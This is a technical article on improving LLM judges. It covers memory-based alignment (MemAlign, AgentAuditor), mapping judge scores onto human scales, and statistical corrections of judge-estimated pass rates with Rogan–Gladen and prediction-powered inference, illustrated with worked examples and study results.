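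One chatbot declined to explain how to damage a company's reputation with false information, but described how such campaigns work and how to respond to them. The expert commented that this was not a refusal. Under the resulting rule, the judge should count an answer as valid if it rejects the harmful request and then offers a lawful explanation.

With 50 comments in memory, a judge based on GPT-5.4 nano improved from a kappa of 0.620 to 0.742 on 249 held-out answers. The published rates imply that only 22 of these answers broke the rules. The judge caught 18 of them instead of 13, and raised 7 false alarms instead of 5. Even if it still caught all of the original 13, the five changed verdicts would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. This result therefore supports Databricks' findings only weakly.

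### AgentAuditor

*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory for judges that decide whether an AI agent has acted safely. People only need to label each stored case safe or unsafe, because the model writes the reasons. The model tags every recorded interaction with its setting, type of risk and the agent's behaviour. A clustering program then selects a small, varied set of cases for the memory, 24 out of 564 on the benchmark R-Judge. To judge a new interaction, AgentAuditor finds the eight stored cases with the most similar text and keeps the three with the most similar tags.

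On R-Judge, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from 81.2% to 96.1%. Luo and colleagues also varied what the judge received from the memory.

| Material from the memory | Accuracy on R-Judge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.2% |
| All stored cases at once | 72.0% |
| Three random cases | 82.8% |
| The cases ranked fourth to sixth | 91.3% |
| The three best cases, chosen without tags | 94.1% |
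| The three best cases | 96.1% |

Choosing the right cases matters, and showing all of them was worse than showing none. Showing the three best cases without step-by-step reasoning gave 83.3%, so labels alone contributed little here.

The 96.1% is probably a little high, because Luo and colleagues compared clustering methods on R-Judge itself, and a different method with the same number of stored cases reached only about 87%. But the same judge also gained 9 to 23 points on four other datasets.

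A memory can also grow without human labels. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge based on GPT-4.1 that reviews its own verdicts and adds the lessons to its instructions. In one version, it does this only when swapping the two answers in a pair changes its verdict. The share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 52.9% to 64.8% on one benchmark and from 74.7% to 80.8% on another, but it had to process 3.9 times as much text. When it learned from every pair, it processed 10.9 times as much text, and its result on the second benchmark was 72.7%, lower than with no memory at all. Such a judge may become more consistent, but without human feedback it can't learn that a company wants certified views.

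### Conflicting rules and a growing prompt

Guidelines can contradict each other. Suppose a second expert approves a query that reads raw tables to check them for errors. The memory might then contain one guideline that forbids reading raw tables and another that allows it, and the judge would receive both. Someone has to combine them into one guideline that forbids reading raw tables except to check them for errors.

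Cui and colleagues check each new rule for conflicts before adding it, and they keep a third memory for borderline cases. When an expert's only comment on a verdict was "hard to say", the case went into that memory and produced no rule. This seems better than deriving a rule from an unclear comment.

The prompt also grows, because every judgement includes all the guidelines. If each comment produces a guideline of 30 tokens, 50 comments add 1,500 tokens and 1,000 comments add 30,000. Semantic memory can reach length limits and accumulate contradictions, the same problems Databricks criticises in manual prompts. Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* recommends regularly merging duplicates, removing outdated entries and resolving conflicts.

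### Missed cases and wrong entries

The nearest stored case isn't always the most useful one. A new revenue query may retrieve five other revenue queries and miss a refund case that contains the relevant lesson about currency conversion. A general guideline on currency conversion protects against this, but only if an expert's comment has led to one.

AgentAuditor's results suggest that imperfect matches can still help. On a dataset about agents' unintended harmful actions, accuracy was 67.8% without a memory, 86.1% with cases from R-Judge and 90.9% with cases from the same dataset.

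Wrong entries are more dangerous because the judge can repeat a stored mistake in similar cases. When Luo and colleagues reversed 6 of the 24 labels, accuracy fell from 96.1% to 83.3%, and with 12 reversed, the judge did worse than without a memory. Databricks saw a related problem when agents cited their own earlier, incorrect work and then reused the results with more confidence. A second expert should therefore check new entries, especially in a small memory.

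### Privacy of stored cases

MemAlign's episodic memory may contain complete customer conversations. A judge that retrieves one client's case while scoring another's could repeat details from the first case in its rationale. The default embedding model is an OpenAI service, so a company that can't send its data to OpenAI has to choose a different model.

A general guideline can still reveal confidential details of the case it came from. In Databricks' example, a guideline covers which tables to combine for a particular company, and the choice of tables reveals a confidential interest in acquiring it. The safest arrangement is probably a separate memory for each client, with the same access restrictions on guidelines as on the original data. If a client asks for deletion, the team has to remove both the stored case and any guideline that reveals its content.

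### Labels, running costs and upkeep

MemAlign needs few labels. MLflow's *Judge Alignment* sets a minimum of 10 examples, ideally at least 30% good and 30% bad, while Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* recommends 50 to 100. If an expert spends three minutes on the verdict and comment for each example, 50 examples take two and a half hours, and labeling a held-out set takes more time.

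MLflow provides MemAlign, SIMBA and GEPA through the same align function, so a team can test all three on its own labels. The function works with built-in and custom judges, but not with judges that score a whole conversation. MemAlign has replaced SIMBA as the default, although MLflow still labels it experimental. MLflow's *GEPA Alignment Optimizer* suggests GEPA for complex criteria with detailed explanations and MemAlign for simpler tasks.

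The two guides also use the same range for different claims: MLflow promises 30% to 50% fewer errors, while Databricks promises 30% to 50% better agreement. If a judge agrees with experts on 80% of items, halving its errors would raise agreement to 90%, but a 50% improvement in agreement would be impossible because it would push agreement above 100%. Measuring how much a particular judge improves still requires a test on held-out items.

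Alignment costs little, but each judgement is slower and more expensive. Databricks says searching the memory adds 0.8 to 1 second, which matters if a customer is waiting for the judge's approval. If 50 guidelines and five 600-token cases add 4,500 tokens to the prompt, a judgement on gpt-oss-120b costs about $0.0007 more at Together AI's prices. That would cancel out the $1 to $5 saved on an alignment run after roughly 1,400 to 7,400 judgements. The difference is smaller if the optimised prompt also contains long examples.

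Fine-tuning can be cheaper at high volume. Luo and colleagues compared three judges based on Qwen 2.5 7B on the 564 interactions in R-Judge.

| Judge | Labelled examples | Accuracy | GPU hours to prepare | GPU hours to judge R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 70.0% | 0 | 0.31 |
| With AgentAuditor's memory | 24 | 75.3% | 0.13 | 1.22 |
| Fine-tuned | 4,000 | 81.4% | 16 | 0.36 |

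After about 10,000 judgements, the fine-tuned judge would have used less total computing time, though this ignores the cost of labelling 4,000 examples. It was also more accurate, even though its training data came from a different benchmark and the memory's cases came from R-Judge itself. With a larger model, QwQ-32B, the memory reached 95.6%, but the study had no fine-tuned judge of that size for comparison.

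A memory is text, so a team can keep it when changing the judge's underlying model, though some guidelines may then need editing, as an optimised prompt would. Experts can do most of this work by reading the guidelines and correcting verdicts. The team needs an engineer only to connect the memory to the judge and run the tests on held-out items.

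## Mapping a judge's scores onto the human scale

Score mapping, which many papers call calibration, converts a judge's scores after the judge has produced them. Unlike better prompts, new weights and stored feedback, it doesn't change how the judge scores an item. The conversion function can be as simple as subtracting one point. To fit it, a team needs an anchor set, which is a sample of items that both people and the judge have scored. A mapping can make a lenient judge's scores as strict as people's, but it can't make the judge better at telling good answers from bad ones. It costs almost nothing beyond the labels.

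### Shifts and straight lines

The basic methods come from educational testing, where an easy exam poses much the same problem as a lenient judge. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, explains how testing programmes convert scores when one version of an exam is easier than another.

Suppose the anchor set contains 100 support replies. On a five-point scale, the judge gives 5 twos, 15 threes, 40 fours and 40 fives, an average of 4.15. People give 10 ones, 20 twos, 40 threes, 20 fours and 10 fives, an average of 3.00. The simplest mapping subtracts the difference, 1.15, from every judge score. The averages then match, but a 2 becomes 0.85, which is below the scale's minimum, and no reply gets more than 3.85.

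A straight line can also stretch the scores. With μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation of the judge's scores (J) and the human scores (H), the formula that Albano (2016), in *equate Package Vignette*, gives for exams becomes

g(j) = μ_H + (σ_H / σ_J) (j − μ_J).

The standard deviations here are 1.10 for the human scores and 0.85 for the judge's, so the slope is 1.28. A judge score of 5 becomes 4.09, a 4 becomes 2.81 and a 3 becomes 1.52.

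Engineers often fit the line by least squares instead, which minimises the squared gap between the mapped score and the human score on the same item. This multiplies the slope by the correlation between judge and human scores. If the correlation is 0.5, the slope falls to 0.64 and a 5 becomes 3.55, because a high score from an unreliable judge is weak evidence of a good reply. Least squares reduces the error on individual replies, but the mapped scores then have half the spread of the human scores. The method suits a team that acts on single scores, but not one that reports the share of replies that earned a 4 or 5.

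### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression maps each judge score to a new value, minimizing the squared error without ever giving a higher judge score a lower value. It doesn't assume a straight line. Suppose people's ratings averaged 2.0 for the replies the judge scored 2, 2.8 for those it scored 3, 2.6 for those it scored 4 and 3.6 for those it scored 5. Because people rated the 3s higher than the 4s, isotonic regression pools these 55 replies and gives them all their joint average of 2.65.

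*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used this method to adjust the scores of a jury of three language models, which had scored diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel did. The researchers fitted a separate isotonic regression for each juror on each of four criteria, using 300 panel scores of diagnoses by language models and 30 panel evaluations of diagnoses made on the ward. The average difference from the panel fell to zero, but isotonic regression guarantees this on the data used to fit it, so the result doesn't show how well the mapping works on new cases. The mapping also narrowed the spread of the scores, because it raised all of them and none could go above 5.

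### Quantile matching

Quantile matching pairs scores that have the same standing among all scores. If 20% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower, a 3 becomes the human score at the same 20% mark. In symbols,

g(j) = F_H⁻¹( F_J(j) ).

F_J(j) is the share of judge scores at or below j. F_H⁻¹ takes that share and returns the lowest human score for which the share of human scores at or below it is at least that large. On the 100 support replies, this gives the following mapping.

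| Score | Judge's count | Human count | Judge's cumulative share | Human cumulative share | Judge's score becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 10% | – |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 5% | 30% | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 40 | 20% | 70% | 2 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 60% | 90% | 3 |
| 5 | 40 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 5 |

For example, 60% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower. Among the human scores, only 30% are 2 or lower but 70% are 3 or lower, so the judge's 4 becomes a 3.

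The mapped scores are closer to the human ones but still too high, with an average of 3.55. They include 40 fives, compared with 10 from people, and no fours. Even if the judge ranked the replies perfectly, its 40 fives would include 10 replies that people scored 3, 20 that they scored 4 and 10 that they scored 5. Because the judge gave all 40 the same score, no mapping of its scores can separate them.

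A 4 would suit this group better. If the ranking is perfect, assigning 4 instead of 5 lowers the mean absolute error from 0.55 to 0.35. The formula picks 5 because it uses the cumulative share at the top of the group, which is 100%. Albano describes a version for exams that uses percentile ranks, which conventionally count only half of the items at a given score. The group's rank is then 80%, which corresponds to a human score of 4.

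The team needs more information from the judge to separate the fives from one another. Some models return the probability of each possible score, so a 5 with 99% probability can rank above a 5 with 60% probability where 4 was the next most likely score. A finer scale would also help if the judge uses the extra steps.

A judge can match the human distribution and still score individual replies inaccurately. If a judge assigned scores at random but in the same proportions as people, its distribution would match exactly, but its mean absolute error on the support replies would be 1.2 points, worse than the 0.8 from giving every reply a 3. Quantile matching doesn't use information about which judge score belongs to which human score, so a team has to compare the pairs separately.

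### Why a mapping can't repair a ranking

Suppose the judge gives the cold reply about the double charge a 5 and a warmer reply a 4, while people give them a 2 and a 5. Isotonic regression, quantile matching and any line with a positive slope all give a non-decreasing function g, so g(5) is at least as large as g(4) and the cold reply still ranks ahead or ties. The function can't correct this because its only input is the judge's score, which doesn't show whether a reply is cold or warm.

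A decreasing function can help if a judge has used the whole scale backwards, as Llama 3.1 8B partly did with toxicity in the FairBotBench experiment. But it reverses the order of every pair, including those the judge ranked correctly.

Changing the order of items selectively requires information about the items themselves. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) trained a small correction to a frozen judge's hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads an item. Across 14 benchmarks and four judges, this raised the mean rank correlation with human judgments from 0.449 to 0.579. The correction requires access to the judge's internals, whereas a score mapping works on any judge.

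### The Upwork comparison

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested 17 mapping methods at Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. They used five datasets with human scores from 1 to 5, covering summaries, instructions and conversations, and kept 30% of the data for testing. The main judges, all frozen, were GPT-5, Kimi K3, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B.

They favour streaming quantile matching, which updates the mapping after every new label. On a five-point scale, this only requires keeping count of how often the judge and the humans give each score. The table shows the median results for three of the methods. The figures without mapping are calculated from the published percentage improvements. The third column shows the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

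| Method | Mean absolute error | Distance from the human distribution | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mapping | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Straight line, least squares | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |

Quantile matching cut the median error by 31%, but the error from a least-squares line was only 0.02 points higher. The methods differ much more in how well they reproduce the human distribution. Isotonic regression pulls scores towards the middle, which moved the judge's distribution further from the human one. A version of quantile matching that used the judge's probabilities reduced the distance between the two distributions slightly further, to 0.24, but left the error at 0.53.

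The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after mapping. Non-decreasing methods can't reverse the order of two scores, so they change the correlation only slightly, when they merge scores. The other methods didn't improve the ranking either.

BiGGen Bench was the only dataset on which no method brought the error down to the target level. It covers nine capabilities and has a separate rubric for each item. Subasic and colleagues attribute the result to the mixture of rubrics. If a judge's 4 corresponds to a human 3 under one rubric and a human 5 under another, no single function can be right for both. This is plausible, but FLASK also combines several skills into one score, and mapping worked well on it. The target was also the same for all datasets, within 5% of an average error of 0.65, so a dataset that is harder to judge could miss it even if mapping helped.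 Fitting a separate mapping for each of the nine capabilities would have tested the explanation.

More labels brought little improvement. For methods that fit all the data at once, using all the available labels instead of a tenth reduced the error by only 4.3%. Judging by the size of the datasets, a tenth was roughly 60 to 170 anchors per mapping. For methods that update as labels arrive, stopping after 100 left the error about 2% above its final level, and stopping after 200 left it about the same. These fixed limits worked better than five rules for detecting when the mapping had stopped improving.

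### How close cheap judges come to expensive ones

Subasic and colleagues also compared the error of smaller judges with that of GPT-5, averaged over all the mapping methods.

| Judge | Error above GPT-5's before mapping | After mapping |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The two medium-sized judges nearly caught up with GPT-5 but stayed 0.08 and 0.13 points behind Kimi K3. The smallest Llama model improved a lot but remained far behind. Qwen3.5-2B fell further behind, perhaps because up to 20% of its outputs were faulty, compared with less than 3% for the other judges.

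A smaller gap in error doesn't mean a cheap judge can now tell good answers from bad ones as well as GPT-5. Much of a lenient judge's error comes from its leniency, which any mapping removes. In the support-reply example, the unmapped judge is off by at least 1.15 points on average, so even a program that always answers 3 does better. A team that wants to replace an expensive judge should therefore compare rank correlations too, especially if the judge has to choose between answers.

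### A line or a curve: Morandi's comparison

A more flexible function can follow a curved relationship between judge and human scores, but it needs more anchors. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) compared a straight line with a neural flow, in which a small neural network moves each score along a continuous path to its new value. The line came from a Bayesian model with three parameters: an offset, a slope and the size of the remaining error.

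The experiment used GPT-4's scores as the reference instead of human scores, and Morandi simulated the judge's scores by distorting GPT-4's with a formula. The formula lowered the scores, added noise and applied a curve that no straight line can undo. Both methods learned from 100 or 1,500 anchors and were tested on the same 200 items. Kullback–Leibler divergence is another measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is 0 when they are identical.

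| Mapping | Anchors | Error of the average | Mean absolute error | Divergence from the reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.71 | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Line | 100 | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Line | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Flow | 100 | 0.08 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Flow | 1,500 | 0.04 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

Morandi estimates that the line stops improving after about 30 to 50 anchors. Beyond that, its offset and slope hardly change, and the remaining error comes from the curve and the noise. The flow continued to improve with more anchors, and Morandi concludes that it becomes the better choice somewhere between 100 and 1,500.

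The evidence for this switch is weak. The flow had the lower mean absolute error at 100 anchors, so the line did better only on the average and on the shape of the distribution. Its lead on shape may have been luck. When Morandi repeated the line's test 50 times with new random draws, the line's divergence at 100 anchors averaged 0.060, about the same as the flow's 0.058 in its single run. The flow's advantage at 1,500 anchors is more convincing because the formula contained the kind of curve that a flow can learn, though a real judge might have a stronger curve or none.

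The flow also raised the Pearson correlation from 0.896 to 0.922 without changing the ranking of the answers. Two paths in such a flow can't cross, so a higher judge score stays higher. But Pearson correlation also rises when a curved relationship becomes straighter.

### A reusable set of 32 conversations

In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) looked for a small anchor set that others could reuse with any new judge. They used CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers, and took the human score for each conversation from the participants' own survey answers. They drew 1,000 candidate sets at random and kept the one that best aligned several judges' score distributions with the human distribution.

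The table shows the Wasserstein distance that remained on other conversations. Without a mapping it was about 0.70.

| Mapping | 8 random | 32 random | 128 random | 8 selected | 32 selected | 128 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line that matches mean and standard deviation | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Line that minimises the Wasserstein distance | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
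| Least-squares line | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Züfle and colleagues recommend 32 selected conversations and the first kind of line, which needs no search for the best fit. With that line, 32 random conversations did almost as well as the selected ones (0.51 against 0.48). Selection helped more with only eight conversations. The least-squares line did badly because it narrows the distribution of scores, which this test penalises.

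The set's main benefit is that it already has human scores. Anyone with a new judge only has to run it on 32 conversations, about 18 hours of recordings in total, and compute two means and two standard deviations.

The researchers then applied the mappings to 200 new conversations in which people called a human or AI agent to book or change a flight. The recommended line cut the average distance between different judges' distributions of overall scores from 1.44 to 0.29. The judges now used a similar scale, but most were no better at picking the more successful of two calls than a rule that always chose the shorter one. That rule was right 65% of the time, while people agreed with one another 84% of the time. The new data contained human comparisons but no human scores, so the test can't show whether the shared scale matched the human one.

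### Rated examples against rescaling: the "Geometry" study

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) studies judges whose ranking was poor to begin with. Part of the data is answers to medical questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, scored from 0 to 2 on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The untrained judges' scores correlated with human scores at only 0.09 on average.

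Agreement can be measured as the angle between the judge's scores and the human scores, with 0 degrees for a correlation of 1 and 90 degrees for a correlation of 0. On the medical answers, the judges were at about 84 degrees, a correlation of about 0.1. Mapping their scores onto the human distribution changed the angle by at most 0.31 degrees, so differences in scale explained little of the disagreement.

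Mukherjee and colleagues also compared rescaling with showing the judge a few human-rated examples in its prompt. The table gives the results for Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model built for Indian languages.

| Version of Sarvam-M | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.106 |
| Untrained, with up to three rated examples | 0.184 |
| Trained on human labels | 0.136 |
| Trained, rescaled with 20 anchors | 0.086 |
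| Trained, rescaled with 40 anchors | 0.112 |
| Trained, rescaled with 160 anchors | 0.144 |
| Trained, with three rated examples | 0.184 |

With fewer than about 40 anchors, rescaling was so unreliable that the 95% interval for the correlation included zero. Even with 160 anchors, it performed worse than giving the judge three rated examples. Examples can improve a ranking because the judge reads them together with the new item, as it does with the cases in MemAlign's episodic memory.

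This comparison was bound to favour the examples, though, because a line with a positive slope can't change the correlation on a single criterion. It can affect the combined figure only by shifting the four criteria relative to one another. A test of average error might have shown a benefit from rescaling.

The examples didn't produce a good judge either. With a correlation of 0.184, the judge's scores account for about 3% of the variation in the human scores. The gain was also smaller for Gemma 3 (from 0.124 to 0.166) and negligible for Aya Expanse (from 0.011 to 0.019). Training made no difference to Sarvam-M's combined result once it had examples, although the trained version improved on all four criteria and the untrained version didn't improve on completeness.

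People have to rate the examples. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) describes a variant in which the judge first scores an example and is then given that score when it rates new answers. This may make its scores more consistent, but it gives the judge no information about human standards.

### How many anchors are enough

The studies seem to disagree about the number of anchors, but they fitted different functions to very different judges and measured success differently.

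| Study | Judge's correlation with the reference | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morandi | about 0.9 | error and distribution | a line needs 30 to 50 anchors, a flow benefits from 1,500 |
| Subasic and colleagues | about 0.5 | error | little gain after 100 to 200 |
| Züfle and colleagues | 0.1 to 0.3 | distribution | 32 are a reasonable compromise |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | about 0.1 | correlation | unreliable below 40, little or no gain at 160 |

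The judge's correlation with human scores matters most for a least-squares line, because the slope depends on it. If the true correlation is 0.1, a line fitted to 40 random anchors slopes downwards about a quarter of the time, which reverses the judge's ranking. At a correlation of 0.5, this almost never happens. A line that matches means and standard deviations always slopes upwards, which helps explain why Züfle and colleagues could use 32 anchors with weak judges.

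The average is easier to estimate. If the gap between human and judge scores has a standard deviation of one point, 32 anchors determine the average gap to within about 0.35 points either way, and 100 anchors to within 0.2. (A team that needs only a corrected average doesn't have to convert individual scores at all.)

Quantile matching needs more anchors because, as Albano points out, it estimates a separate value for every score. In the example with 100 support replies, the rule that turns a 2 into a 1 is based on only five replies. The rule that turns a 4 into a 3 is also fragile. If judge and human scores were independent, quantile matching would leave a 4 unchanged in about 6% of random samples of 100 anchors and about one in six samples of 32.

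It is therefore reasonable to start with a shift or a line at 30 to 50 anchors and try quantile matching at 100 to 200. A flow is worth testing only if there are a thousand or more anchors and the errors show a clear curve. Before fitting anything, the team should check the rank correlation on the anchors. Morandi suggests watching the slope of the line and investigating the judge if the slope may be below 0.3. But the slope also depends on how spread out the judge's scores are, so the correlation is a clearer warning. If the correlation is close to zero, the judge needs a better prompt, rated examples or training.

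The anchors also have to resemble the items the judge will score. Kolen makes this point about the questions that two exams share, which should be a miniature version of the whole test. Suppose a judge is one point too generous on billing complaints and accurate on everything else. If half of all replies concern billing, the right average correction is 0.5 points, but an anchor set that is three-quarters billing complaints would give 0.75. For the same reason, cases that a team reviewed because the judge had probably got them wrong make a poor anchor set.

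### Upkeep and cost

Score mapping requires no rationales, no access to the model and very little computing. Subasic and colleagues fitted each mapping in less than 10 milliseconds on a laptop, and converting a score adds no noticeable delay. Someone who knows basic statistics can do the work in a spreadsheet. The main cost is the human labels. Each criterion needs its own mapping, so a rubric with five criteria and 100 anchors requires 500 human scores, plus a held-out set to test the result.

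When the team changes the judge's prompt or underlying model, it can keep the human scores, run the new judge on the same anchors, and refit the mapping. It needs new human scores only if the criteria or the items change.

Refitting without new labels can hide real changes, however. Kolen describes a testing programme that converts every session's scores to an average of 50, which makes it impossible to see whether later candidates did better. The same would happen if a team matched each month's judge scores to last year's human distribution, because the average would not change even if the chatbot had improved. The team should fit the mapping on items that both people and the judge have scored, and refit it only when there are new human scores or a new judge.

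## Correcting a judge's averages with a human-labelled sample

Many users of a judge want to know what share of a chatbot's replies is good, or which of several chatbots is best, and never look at individual verdicts. The judge's average can be right even if many verdicts are wrong, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed replies cancel out. They rarely cancel exactly, but a team can estimate the remaining error from a small human-labelled sample and subtract it from the average. Unlike a score mapping, this correction doesn't change the scores of individual items.

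### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Suppose a judge passes 62% of a support bot's replies. The meaning of that figure depends on the judge's sensitivity q₁ (the share of good replies it passes, also called recall) and its specificity q₀ (the share of bad replies it fails). If θ is the share of replies that people would pass, the judge's reported pass rate is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

because it passes q₁ of the good replies and 1 − q₀ of the bad ones. Solving for θ gives

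θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the formula corrects the reported 62% to (0.62 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 53.3%. Of 1,000 replies, 533 would be good. The judge would pass 480 of those and 140 of the 467 bad ones, which together make up the reported 62%.

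The error depends on the true pass rate. This judge overestimates the rate when fewer than 75% of replies are good and underestimates it when more are. It also understates progress, since a true improvement of 10 points raises the reported rate by only 6.

Statisticians call the denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad replies equally often. The correction divides by J, so it magnifies every error in the figures that go into it. When J is 0.6, a one-point error in the reported pass rate becomes a 1.7-point error in the corrected rate. If sensitivity is 0.6 and specificity is 0.5, J is 0.1 and the same error grows to 10 points.

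The team also has to estimate the two rates from human labels, which adds uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval measures this uncertainty with a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. With 200 randomly chosen labels and an unlimited number of judged replies, the interval extends about 8.8 points either side of 53.3%. For a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 and a true pass rate of 50%, it widens to 34 points either side.

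Averaging the 200 human labels alone would give an interval of 6.9 points either way, so in this example the team would do better to ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge is more precise than human labels alone. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both, even at a 50% pass rate, the most favourable case. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers. None met this condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

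The intervals were reliable. Lee and colleagues estimated six models' win rates on Chatbot Arena with 10% of the comparisons labelled, and their 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of random splits.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, and ignores the human pass rate in the sample. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for machine-learning predictions in general, makes more direct use of them:

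estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled items + average of (human − judge) on the labelled items.

Suppose the judge passes 62% of 10,000 replies, and people label another 200 chosen at random. The judge wrongly passed 28 of the 200 and wrongly failed 11. The human label minus the judge's label is −1 for the 28, +1 for the 11 and 0 for the rest. These differences average −17/200, or −8.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the pass rate is 62 − 8.5 = 53.5%. The same calculation works for scores from 1 to 5.

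The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 √( σ²_D / n + σ²_J / N ),

where σ²_D is the variance of the difference on the n labelled items and σ²_J the variance of the judge's verdicts on the N unlabelled ones. With enough unlabelled items, only the first term matters. PPI then beats human labels alone if the difference varies less than the human labels do.

If the true pass rate is 50%, the human labels have a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the judge disagrees with people on 15% of replies, half in each direction, the difference between its verdict and the human label is +1 on 7.5% of replies and −1 on another 7.5%, so the difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.15. With 200 labels, the squared standard error of the corrected average is 0.15/200 = 0.00075, ignoring error from the unlabelled items. Matching that with human labels alone would take 0.25/0.00075 = 333 labels. When the error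 from the unlabelled items is included, the 200 labels give the same precision as 323 human labels alone if there are 10,000 unlabelled items, but only 250 if there are 1,000.

A poor judge widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as people label a random sample. The judge's expected average is then the same on labelled and unlabelled items, so the second part of the estimate removes, on average, whatever the judge contributes to the first, leaving the human average. Even if the judge flips a coin, the estimate is right on average, but 200 labels then give only as much precision as 100 would without the judge.

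So PPI can also be less precise than ignoring the judge, and this happens easily when most items are good. The judge described earlier agreed with experts on 90 of 100 support replies and had a kappa of 0.56. Experts passed 90% of those replies, so their labels varied little, and PPI with 200 expert labels and this judge is only about as precise as 187 expert labels alone.

A tuned version from *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

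estimate = human average on the labelled items + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled items − judge's average on the labelled items).

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 uses only the human labels. With the best λ and plenty of unlabelled items, n human labels give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) labels would without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between judge and human verdicts. The 200 labels are then equivalent to 302 with the 90% judge, and to 392 in the 15% example, compared with 333 under the original method. Even a nearly useless judge does almost no harm, since at a correlation of 0.1 the 200 labels are equivalent to 202.

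### When the labelled items aren't a random sample

PPI's guarantee depends on how the team chose the labelled items. Suppose the team labels only replies that the judge failed. In the 62% example, 14% of those replies are good, so the human labels average 14 points higher than the judge's scores. PPI adds that difference to 62% and estimates 76%, although the true rate is 53.3%. Labelling more failed replies would narrow the interval but leave the estimate near 76%.

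Old labels cause a similar problem. If 70% of last month's replies were good, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passed 72% of them, so PPI's correction was −2 points. Applied to this month's pass rate of 62%, it gives 60%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 53.3%, because it takes only the judge's two error rates from the old labels. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. In their simulations, it remained unbiased when the pass rate changed, but PPI became biased.

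The labels for the correction also have to be separate from those used to align the judge. Otherwise the judge may agree with people more often on the labelled items than on the rest, which would make the correction too small. This is especially likely if the judge has a memory, as MemAlign's does.

### How the estimators compare

If the labelled items are a random sample of the items being measured, PPI is the better choice. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that PPI has smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction, unless the judge is perfect. They also proved that for pass/fail verdicts, no standard estimator does better than PPI++ with the best weight. The table applies their formulas to the support bot with a true pass rate of 53.3%, again ignoring error from the unlabelled replies.

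| Use of 200 random labels | 95% interval | Human labels alone with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human average only | ±6.9 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±8.8 points | 123 |
| PPI | ±6.0 points | 268 |
| PPI++ | ±5.4 points | 323 |

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated 10% of the votes as labelled in each of 1,000 random splits. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. In some comparisons, the uncorrected judge's intervals missed the true win rate in every split.

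These results show that correction is necessary, but not that the judges helped. Each test had only 41 to 49 labels, which alone would have given intervals 0.23 to 0.26 wide by the usual formula. Both judges were weak on this task, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

### Comparing two systems

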